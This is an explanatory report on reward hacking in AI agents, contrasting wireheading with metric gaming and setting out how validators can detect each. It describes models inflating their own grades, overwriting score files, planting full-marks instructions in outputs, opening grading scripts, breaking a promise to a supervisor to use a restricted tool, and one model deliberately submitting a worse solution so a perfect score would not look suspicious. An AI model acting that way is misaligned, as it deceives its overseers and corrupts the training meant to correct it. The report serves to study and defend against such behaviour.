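# Wireheading and metric gaming: why score-maximising loops degrade and how to detect it

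## Two ways to raise a score without doing the job

Reward hacking occurs when an AI agent raises a measured score without producing what its designers meant the score to track. It takes two forms. In wireheading, the agent changes how the score is produced or read, for example by overwriting a number in a results file. The term comes from experiments on rats. In metric gaming, the agent leaves the measurement alone and exploits something the measurement misses. Economists and social scientists described the human counterparts of both long before anyone trained a language model.

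### The goal and its stand-in

Suppose a program summarises news articles. Its owners' goal is summaries that are accurate, short and useful to someone who has not read the article. They can't check thousands of summaries a day by hand, so they have a second program grade each one between 0 and 1, and they adjust the first program until it earns higher grades. The grade is a proxy, or score, a measurable quantity that they optimise in place of the goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) introduces the problem with a very similar agent.

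Using a proxy is normal. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Each is related to what people care about but leaves part of it out. Neth grants that people can act on a proxy when the real value is too complicated to measure. Without any proxy, the summariser's owners could not train it at all.

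The usual way of adjusting such a program is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its policy so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. (For a language model, these are the probabilities of the next piece of text.) *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes the exchange as a turn-based game in which the agent sends an action *a*ₜ at step *t* and gets back an observation *o*ₜ and a reward *r*ₜ. The best policy has the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. This set-up includes the reward but not the goal itself.

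When there is no formula for quality, developers often train a reward model. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and fit a neural network to predict those choices. The network's prediction then serves as the reward. The summariser's score therefore approximates the raters' preferences, which themselves only approximate how accurate and useful a summary is.

A loop is any process that acts, receives a score and changes itself to score higher next time. Reinforcement learning is one, and so is an engineer who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best, or an office that rearranges its work around a quarterly target. Optimisation pressure is how far the loop has moved the system from its starting behaviour in search of a higher score. For language models, researchers often express it as a KL divergence, which compares the trained policy π with the original policy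 π₀ over all possible outputs *y*:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)]

The result, in units called nats, is zero when both policies give every output the same probability, and it grows as they part.

How hard a score is optimised matters because a flawed score can still be a good guide for a while. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes systems that people optimise on a metric until further optimisation does nothing or does harm. Here, overoptimisation means the harmful stage, when the proxy still rises but performance on the goal falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this possibility by defining a proxy as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Very few proxies meet this condition.

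### Editing the grade, pleasing the grader

Suppose the summariser's average grade climbs from 0.70 to 0.85 and the summaries are no better than before.

The program may be able to write files, and its grades may sit in a file on the same machine. If it issues a command during training that replaces a 0.70 with a 1.00, the reward goes up, so training makes that command more likely, and before long the program issues it every time. Tampering with the score in this way is called wireheading. It could also happen elsewhere in the reward channel, the chain of sensors, people, code and records that turns what happened into a number. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) names several links an agent might interfere with: the human feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the reward model receives, the code that runs it, and the memory register that holds the result.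 For the summariser, that would mean altering the raters' answers, giving the grader somebody else's summary, editing the grading script, or overwriting the grade.

The other way is metric gaming, in which the program does nothing except write text. The raters worked in a hurry and tended to prefer longer summaries with a confident tone, and the grader learned that preference along with the rest. Over training, the summaries get longer and more confident in tone. Nobody has touched the file, and each grade is the one the grader gives to that text.

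Africa and Ting formalise the distinction by separating the implemented reward, which depends on an observation *o*, from the intended reward, which depends on the true state of the world *s*. An action *a* is task-focused if it influences the observation only through the state *s*′ that it brings about, so that O(*o*|*s*′, *a*) = O(*o*|*s*′). An agent wireheads when it chooses an action that breaks this equation to get a better observation. For the summariser, this means that two runs ending in the same summary should have the same chances of each grade. If they don't, something other than the summary is affecting the grade. The test depends on what one counts as the state, because even an action that overwrites the grade passes if *s*′ includes the grade file.

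Some cases are hard to classify. Majha and colleagues discuss a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees disorder, and so has an incentive to close its eyes. Closing its eyes shuts off a sensor, so it is wireheading by the definition above. Africa and Ting mention a robotic gripper that learned to hover between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object, which they class as an exploited loophole. The gripper took advantage of the camera's angle but left the camera working, so it counts as metric gaming, though one could reasonably call it wireheading.

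Distinguishing gaming from wireheading is useful because they need different fixes. Africa and Ting point out that gaming calls for a reward that better captures the intent of the task, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its own reward signal. A length penalty does not stop a program from writing its own grades, and summaries stay just as long after the grade file is locked.

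Researchers do not agree on the names. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats wireheading as a form of reward hacking in which the agent assigns itself high reward "by fiat". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* splits reward hacking into reward gaming and reward tampering, and that is the division adopted here, with metric gaming and wireheading as the two names. Others cut elsewhere:

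- *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps "wireheading" for tampering with the reward program's code or output, and has a separate term, feedback tampering, for influencing how that program learns.
- Majha and colleagues set wireheading beside "specification gaming", the exploiting of flaws in the reward function, and conjecture that no other kind of misalignment exists.
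- *AI Finds A Way* (2026) equates reward hacking with specification gaming, then separates flawed scoring rules from environments with bugs, across a boundary that it calls fuzzy.
- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) goes by timing, with reward hacking in training and specification gaming in deployment.

Two published rates of "reward hacking" may therefore count different things, and anyone comparing them has to look up the definitions first.

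### Rats, targets and a boat

The word wireheading goes back to experiments at McGill University, reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954). James Olds had put an electrode into a rat's brain, missed the region he was aiming at, and noticed that the animal kept returning to the corner of the box where it received a mild shock. Thompson's biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) reprints Olds's own account. The experimenters withheld food from the rat for 24 hours, then placed it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received a shock halfway along the right arm. It learned to go to that point and stop there, and never went on to the food. A rat with a lever that switched on the current pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed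 about seven more times and went to sleep.

In a popular version of the story, found in AISafety.info's *What is “wireheading”?*, some of the rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. There are no such deaths in the passage that Thompson reprints. The comparison with AI is also inexact, because the experimenters wired the rats, whereas a wireheading agent finds its own way to the signal.

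The literature on metric gaming starts with Charles Goodhart, a British economist who remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart meant real regularities, not spurious ones, but these depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The summariser's grader relies on a similar regularity. Among summaries that people wrote with no grader in mind, the longer ones may well have been better, because they contained more of the facts. That stops being true once a program lengthens its summaries to raise its grade.

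In the 1970s, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a more pessimistic version, now known as Campbell's law. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. Campbell's examples cover both ways of raising a score. Some police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes did not record complaints they had failed to solve, which altered the count itself. In Texarkana, contractors paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to questions that would be on it.

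The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, places it on page 308 of her 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, which discussed the audit of British universities. Keith Hoskin had written nearly the same thing a year earlier.

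OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case in AI, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just after they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps on the way to an outcome. The rewards for hitting targets changed which strategy was best.

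The counter in that game worked correctly, so the boat is a case of metric gaming. Games can offer the other route too. Super Mario World has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that an agent could in theory use it to give itself a higher score. The problem can also occur without task-specific training. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models without such training earned high visible reward in simple test worlds while doing worse on safety objectives hidden from them.

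Many scores today are approval scores, which record how much an audience or a judging model likes an output. Examples include thumbs up from readers and a language model's verdict on which of two summaries is more engaging. Some people call such a rating a "resonance score", and this report uses the term in that sense, though it is not standard and has no agreed formula. Approval scores encourage sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they would like to hear. Anthropic classes both sycophancy and the boat race as specification gaming.

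### The score rose, so did the goal?

A validator is a person or procedure that uses something other than the optimised score to check whether a gain is real. It may be an editor who reads a sample of summaries, or a monitor, which is a model or classifier that reads an agent's output, reasoning or internal activity and rates how likely gaming is. Validators often use a reference measure, a second measure of the goal that the loop does not optimise. For the summariser, this could be how many factual questions readers can answer from the summary alone. When the average grade rises, the validator has to distinguish between four explanations.

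| Explanation | The summaries | The measurement | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | Better | Intact | The program stopped inventing figures |
| Noise | Much as before | Intact | This week's articles were easier to summarise |
| Metric gaming | No better, perhaps worse | Intact | The program writes long, confident summaries |
| Wireheading | Could be anything | Altered | The program writes its own grades |

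Noise is the easiest of the four to forget. If grades vary from article to article with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the owners grade a hundred new articles each week, each weekly average has a standard error of 0.02. The difference between two weeks has a standard error of about 0.028, so chance alone could produce a rise from 0.70 to 0.73. Selection makes this worse. If an engineer tries twenty equally good versions of the program, each on its own hundred articles, the best of the twenty will on average score nearly 0.04 above the true level.

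Both explanations can also be true at once. In one of Africa and Ting's experiments, a model that graded itself kept an accuracy of 0.75 on simple arithmetic while inflating its grades. A summariser may likewise have stopped inventing figures and started padding in the same month, in which case the validator has to estimate how much of the rise came from each change. One rough way is to trim the new summaries to their old length and grade them again. If the average drops from 0.85 to 0.75, length accounts for at most 0.10 of the 0.15 rise, and probably less, since trimming also removes some facts.

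## Checking whether the agent can reach its own reward

A validator can start looking for wireheading before reading any summaries, by checking whether the program can change the number the training script receives by any method other than writing a better or worse summary. If it can't, tampering did not cause the rise from 0.70 to 0.85. Otherwise, the rise is weak evidence of anything until somebody has blocked that method or shown that the program never used it.

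### Drawing the channel

The procedure is to draw the reward channel backwards from the number that the training script uses. The script reads that number from a results file, which a grading script writes after running the grader. The grader takes an article and a summary. It was trained on the raters' choices, which they made on a web page that one of the engineers set up.

For each link, the validator lists who or what can change the things that pass through it, and flags the link if the summariser is on the list. The list is based on permissions, so if the summariser runs under the same user account as the grading script and can overwrite it, the validator flags the link even if there is no attempt in the logs. The validator should also flag read access. A program that can only read the grading script can't change a grade by editing it, but it can learn exactly which features earn marks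 and supply them, which is metric gaming.

Some routes to the reward run through people and take months. Suppose the owners retrain the grader every month on fresh ratings. By the third month the raters have read thousands of the program's summaries, and their idea of a normal summary may have shifted towards what the program writes. If an engineer reads the program's notes on a run before deciding which version to keep, those notes are also part of the reward channel. A monitor becomes part of it too once its verdicts count towards the reward.

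The summary is an awkward link to check, because the program is supposed to affect it. It could include an instruction to award full marks. By Africa and Ting's test this isn't wireheading, since the instruction works only through the summary. The validator should flag it anyway, because a better set of raters won't fix a grader that follows instructions in the text it grades.

### What a reward-maximiser would do with an open link

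In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to replace any observation with any other. Reward is part of the observation. An agent that maximises reward will therefore set the box to show the maximum at every step, because nothing it could do in the world would give it more reward.

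Ring and Orseau gave other motives to the same kind of idealised agent, which has unlimited computing power. An agent with a fixed goal also uses the box if it judges from its observations whether it has reached the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment has little reason to use the box, since it learns nothing from an observation it chose itself. So the summariser's owners would gain nothing by replacing "get a high grade" with "see a log entry that reports a good summary".

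One might hope that a careful enough learner could notice when its rewards are false. Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues showed in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that, without further assumptions, it can't. In their model each state *s* has a true reward, and a corruption function *C* turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward(*s*) = *C*(*s*, true reward(*s*))

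The agent sees only the observed reward, which may be a corrupted version of the true reward. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. It proves that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

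For example, suppose the summariser can write in a plain or a florid style, and the grader gives florid summaries 1 and plain ones 0. The grader could be right, or it could have the values backwards, so that plain summaries deserve 1 and florid ones 0. The grades are the same in both cases, so the summariser behaves the same way in both. If it writes florid summaries with probability *p*, it loses 1 − *p* if the grader is right and *p* if the grader is wrong. For any *p*, the larger of these losses is at least ½, and the most any policy could lose is 1. Grading another million summaries in the same way would not help, because those grades would also be the same in both cases.

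Everitt and colleagues favour richer feedback as the solution. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent gets information about a state's reward only from that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupted signal against. With richer feedback, the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, for instance from a person who judges a description of it. If at most *q* of the sources are corrupt, a majority among 2*q* + 1 of them gives the right answer. For the summariser, that might mean three graders on separate machines, if the program can tamper with no more than one. Three copies of the same grader would not meet this condition, because the same confident tone would mislead all three.

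Everitt, Marcus Hutter and others later asked which links an agent has an incentive to interfere with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2019 and revised in 2021, uses causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each action, state and reward and an arrow wherever one affects another. If a chain of arrows leads from an action through some node to the agent's reward, the agent can gain by controlling that node. The paper distinguishes two ways to do this. An agent can change the reward function, as the summariser would by editing the grading script, or change only the function's inputs, for example by handing the grader a summary that a journalist wrote.

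One proposed defence against tampering with the reward function is to change how the agent plans. Let *R*ₜ be the reward function in force at step *t*, and *s*ₜ the state at that step. An ordinary planner at step *k* looks for the actions that maximise the sum of *R*ₜ(*s*ₜ) over future steps, and it can raise that sum by replacing the reward function with a more generous one. The alternative planner scores every future state with its current function, so it maximises the sum of *R*ₖ(*s*ₜ). Suppose the plan is to rewrite the grading script so that it always returns 1.00, and then to submit blank pages. The ordinary planner predicts a perfect record because the rewritten script will do the grading. The alternative planner rejects the plan because it evaluates the blank pages with today's script, which would give them a low score.

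This remedy can give the agent a reason to stop its owners from correcting the reward function, even when the present one is wrong, if it foresees that a new function will lead its later self to act differently. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that ignores this future change in behaviour and so has no such incentive, but it may not carry through its plans. Neither version deals with tampered inputs, because today's script would also give a high grade to the journalist's summary. For tampered inputs, they suggest rewarding the agent according to its best estimate of the true state instead of its raw observations. All of this assumes an agent that predicts outcomes and scores them, but the summariser's training script just uses the number it finds in the file.

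*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) describes a magic box that displays how well the world is going, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display and passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent can form two hypotheses from its records, that reward equals the number on the box or that it equals the number the camera reads. As long as the camera has a clear view of the box, every observation fits both.

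To tell them apart, the agent could hold a piece of paper with "1" on it in front of the lens and see whether the reward goes to 1. This test will always favour the camera hypothesis, because reward reaches the agent through the camera. The designers cannot supply evidence for the other hypothesis, since any reward they send also comes through the camera. Likewise, the summariser's training history fits "the grade tracks the quality of the summary" and "the grade is whatever the file contains" equally well. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably run the experiment and then intervene in its own reward. This assumes, among other things, that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, that it loses little by running the experiment, and that it has no strong built-in leaning towards the hypothesis its designers prefer. The last assumption seems to me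 the most doubtful for language models, which learn an enormous amount from human text before they receive any reward.

### Two small models that graded themselves

Africa and Ting reduce the argument to a short lemma and then test it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and some tampering action is available in every state and always yields an expected reward of 1. Suppose also that every honest action yields at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1. Then tampering is the best action in every state, for any discount factor γ from 0 up to but not including 1. (The discount factor is the weight that a reward loses with each step of delay.)

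The proof takes three lines:

- Tampering at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No policy can earn more, since no reward exceeds 1.
- One honest action followed by the best possible play earns at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ).
- The difference is at least 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − *r* = 1 − *r*, which is positive.

If the summariser's honest grades average 0.85, it earns at least 0.15 less reward per step, on average, by working honestly than by tampering. Better summaries shrink this gap but don't close it as long as honest work averages less than a perfect grade. The lemma no longer applies if tampering sometimes fails, or if the owners catch it and dock the reward, because tampering's expected reward then drops below 1. The lemma also describes the best policy, which a training run may never find.

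To see whether training does find it, Africa and Ting fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In the control condition, the reward was an external grade of the model's answer. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was still the external grade. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

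Summarisation gave the clearest result. When Llama's own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was near 0.05. In the control, which used external grading, both were about 0.20. Accuracy here means ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so 0.20 does not mean that one summary in five was right.

Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it reached about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the reward ignored it. The ignored-grade condition is needed because the self-grading models differ from the control in two ways, since they both assess themselves and set their own reward. Models may overrate their summaries simply because they are asked to grade them. The ignored-grade condition uses the same two-step prompt, so it includes that overconfidence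 and removes only the link from grade to reward. There, any grade for a given answer earns the same reward, so training doesn't consistently push grades up or down. Control of the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so.

That 0.37 may not come entirely from higher self-grades, because inflation also grows when accuracy falls. If the models in the ignored-grade condition were about as accurate as the control, their average self-grade was about 0.75, and linking the grade to reward raised self-grades by roughly 0.2 and lowered accuracy by roughly 0.15.

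Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, on film reviews, where the right answer is clear. Africa and Ting suspect that the model's expected reward for honest effort is lower on a vague task, so the advantage of a guaranteed 1 becomes clear earlier in training. The experiment can't confirm this because the tasks also differ in other ways.

Both models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and a frontier model might not tamper with its reward, or might do so less visibly. The tampering was also about as easy as it could be, because the models only had to write a high number, which the task already allowed. They did not have to find a file or break a rule. The results show that training can lead a model to tamper when the setup allows it, but not whether the model would bypass safeguards to do so. Loops that reward a model's own confidence or its majority answer create a similar opportunity.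 Africa and Ting warn that cutting the link between self-assessment and reward may not be enough for more capable models, because a model that knows its self-assessments influence deployment could inflate them even without a reward.

### Does training by reward produce a system that seeks reward?

The theorists' agents maximise reward by definition, but Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training by reward need not produce such an agent. The training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it. The trained policy may never represent reward at all. It may instead have learned habits, or goals that happened to coincide with reward during training. Training can only strengthen tampering that has occurred, so an agent that never tampers with the grade file never learns that doing so increases its reward.

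Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) accept the distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They mention a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right, which earned it plenty of reward even though it was pursuing neither the reward nor the coin.

The objection is less reassuring if the program sometimes tampers by chance. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of a behaviour by its reward and then rescales so that the frequencies add up to one. If editing the file earns 1.00 and ordinary work earns 0.70, the odds of an edit grow by a factor of 1/0.70, or about 1.43, per round. Edits that start as one attempt in 10,000 make up half of all attempts after 26 rounds, though their frequency stays at zero if there are none to begin with. The calculation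 doesn't assume that the program wants anything, so training can still fill the owners' file with scores of 1.00 even if Turner is right about motives.

The Price equation, from biology, is a general form of this sum. It splits the change in a trait's average level into a selection term, which is the covariance of the trait with fitness divided by average fitness, and a transmission term for changes in the trait itself. If reward is fitness and half of all attempts edit the file, the covariance is 0.075 and the average reward is 0.85, so the share of attempts that edit the file rises by about 0.09 in the next round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The experimenters followed three internal features over 20 training steps, holding the feature scores fixed so that only selection could change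 the averages. The features moved in the direction of their initial correlation with reward, though the size and path of the change varied. A trait that covaries with reward can also become more common without helping to earn it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar argument about motives. In its behavioural selection model, a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, though how likely the pattern was before selection also matters. Wanting reward is one such pattern. Researchers can now measure whether it beats a collection of narrow habits.

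Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else doesn't work well, because capable models suspect they are being tested. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe what a grader rewards.

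Changing one belief would still leave a loophole. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have inferred that users like them too. The experimenters therefore trained two copies. In one copy's documents the grader prefers a feature *f* and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

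grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the other party prefers it

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. In a check on short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each of three models had been deliberately trained to please: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership.

They then applied it to checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. In a sharper test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if its documents described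 a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent if they described one that rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40 and 24 percent, a gap of 16 points.

The direction of the effect is easier to trust than its exact size. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably because the text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Højmark and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the documents differed in some other way. Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a further check on models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. For one based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A weaker reward-hacking model based on Kimi K2.5 moved far less.

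vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and could not reproduce the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning automatically produces reward-seeking.

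Varied training may be part of the explanation. A habit such as running right helps in one kind of task, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. *Physics of RL* finds, in a toy mathematical model, that more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it was very rare to begin with. This fits Turner's account of reward as a force that selects among computations. But if real training behaves like the toy model, there is less reason to hope that the selected computations will have nothing to do with reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines. Van der Weij and colleagues propose such measurements as a shared basis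 for testing the arguments about how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

Reward-seeking, where it exists, may also depend on the setting. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst, most hackable training tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. On ungraded requests it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the prompt announced a grade and a grader was in plain view, the experimenters could get it to do things it had otherwise refused. The motive is also uncertain. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, but says several similar motives are about as plausible and carry different risks.

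For a validator, the dispute matters less than it might seem, because an open link is dangerous whether the agent seeks reward or merely stumbles on the link often enough for training to reinforce using it. Some models do look for such links. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 checkpoints opened grading scripts or ran queries aimed at the grader in up to a third of samples on their reward-seeking tests. One model added irrelevant text-parsing code because a grader file in its workspace checked for it. The researchers also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

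### The summariser's channel, link by link

For the summariser, the finished drawing might produce the following checklist.

| Link | What the program could do | What the owners should do |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Give the grader an easier article | Let the grader fetch the article from a store that the program can't write to |
| Summary | Submit somebody else's text | Take the text straight from the program's output |
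| Grader's prompt | Add a line asking for full marks | Insert such lines into old summaries and see whether grades move |
| Grader and grading script | Alter them, or read them for hints | Keep both on a machine where the program has no account |
| Raters | Shift their standards over months of exposure | Mix in summaries from other sources, and re-rate some old pairs |
| Results file | Overwrite a grade | Have the grading machine send grades directly to the training script |
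| Program's own notes | Praise its own work | Keep them out of the reward and out of decisions about which version to keep |

If the program has already been running with some of these links open, the owners can check the recorded grades. They take a random sample of logged summaries, grade them again on a clean machine with a saved copy of the grader, and compare each new grade with the recorded one. The same grader should give the same text nearly the same grade, so this comparison avoids the variation between articles that affects weekly averages. To raise the average from 0.70 to 0.85 purely by replacing grades of 0.70 with 1.00, the program would have had to alter half of them. A sample of ten would miss that about one time in a thousand. Smaller amounts of tampering need larger samples. If the program altered 1 percent of the grades, a sample of 100 would miss all the altered grades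 37 percent of the time, and a sample of 500 would miss them all less than 1 percent of the time.

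## How hard a score can be pushed before it misleads

Even if the owners have closed every link in that table, so that the summariser can raise its grades only through the text it writes, the grader still makes mistakes. The harder the owners select for high grades, the more often they pick a summary that scored well by mistake. Whether this wastes effort or makes the summaries worse depends on how large the biggest mistakes are and which summaries they affect.

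### The goal plus an error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. To represent optimisation, they keep only the share *α* of candidates with the highest scores and see how *M* and *G* relate among those. (Taking the best of *n* candidates is roughly the same as keeping a share of 1/*n*.) In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between *M* and *G* drops to about zero as *α* shrinks, so selecting harder is useless. In the strong form it becomes negative, and selecting harder does damage.

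Which form occurs depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the tail of the error). For example, suppose the true quality of summaries is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the grader's raw score is quality plus an error, with no cap at 1. The error is always at least 0.1, and its chance of exceeding a larger value *x* is (0.1/*x*)^2.5. This is a power law, so large errors are uncommon but never negligible. The owners keep every summary that scores above some bar.

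| Bar | Summaries kept | Average quality of those kept | How much likelier a perfect summary is to pass than a worthless one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 | Equally likely |
| 1.06 | 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 366 times |
| 2 | 1 in 730 | 0.64 | 5.7 times |
| 11 | 1 in 110,000 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

To reach a score of 11, a perfect summary needs an error of 10 and a worthless one needs an error of 11. If errors follow a power law, those are almost equally likely, so quality hardly affects which summaries pass, and their average quality falls back towards that of summaries chosen at random.

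If the error instead exceeds *x* with probability e^(−10*x*), an exponential tail, a perfect summary is about 22,000 times as likely as a worthless one to clear any bar above 1. Average quality then stays at 0.90 however high the owners set the bar, which is the weak form. Normally distributed errors have an even thinner tail, so the perfect summary's advantage grows with the bar and average quality keeps rising.

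El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the score and the goal have a correlation of *ρ* across all candidates, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than

*α* = √(1/*ρ*² − 1)

With a correlation of 0.9, the owners should select no fewer than the top 49 percent. With a correlation of 0.99, they can select as few as the top 14 percent. Selecting only the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

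These numbers hold only if the error is independent of the goal and has a tail like a power law, and the goal has a thinner tail than the error. The rule also ignores constants. In the invented example, the overall correlation is 0.89, so the rule puts the stopping point at about the top 52 percent, but average quality keeps rising until the owners select only about the top 10 percent. The limits are far looser when errors are normally distributed, because the score then stays usefully correlated with the goal down to a share of roughly e^(−1/(2*ε*²)), where *ε* is the √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the rule above. That share is the top 12 percent for a correlation of 0.9, and one candidate in 50 billion for 0.99.

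A validator who knows only the overall correlation can't tell whether a score is safe to optimise hard. It helps to measure the grader's errors on the highest-scoring summaries separately, because a sample of ordinary summaries will contain few of the errors that matter.

### Errors that favour bad work

Independence means that the grader is as likely to greatly overrate a good summary as a bad one. This is doubtful for real graders, because the summaries they overrate most may be the ones that confidently state invented facts, and those are also among the worst.

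El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail for worse candidates. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity. They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure has a 0.8 correlation with true satisfaction. Yet the algorithm it ranks first achieves a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm.

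Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and work through two cases. In the first, goal and error are both normally distributed and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the average goal grows in proportion to the bar *m*:

average *G* above the bar ≈ *m* (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If the goal has variance *a* = 1, the error has variance *b* = 0.25 and their covariance *c* is 0, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of the goal. With *c* = 0.3, it brings 0.7. The correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates still goes to zero, but the goal keeps rising, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form. A validator who looked only at the correlation would raise a false alarm.

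Their second case combines a thin-tailed goal with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is small. The average goal then falls to its minimum as the bar rises. They call only this outcome "strong", a stricter usage than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because in this construction a lighter tail makes large errors coincide more closely with low values of the goal. A thin error tail is therefore reassuring only if the validator also knows something about how the errors relate to the goal.

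### Almost every score can mislead somewhere

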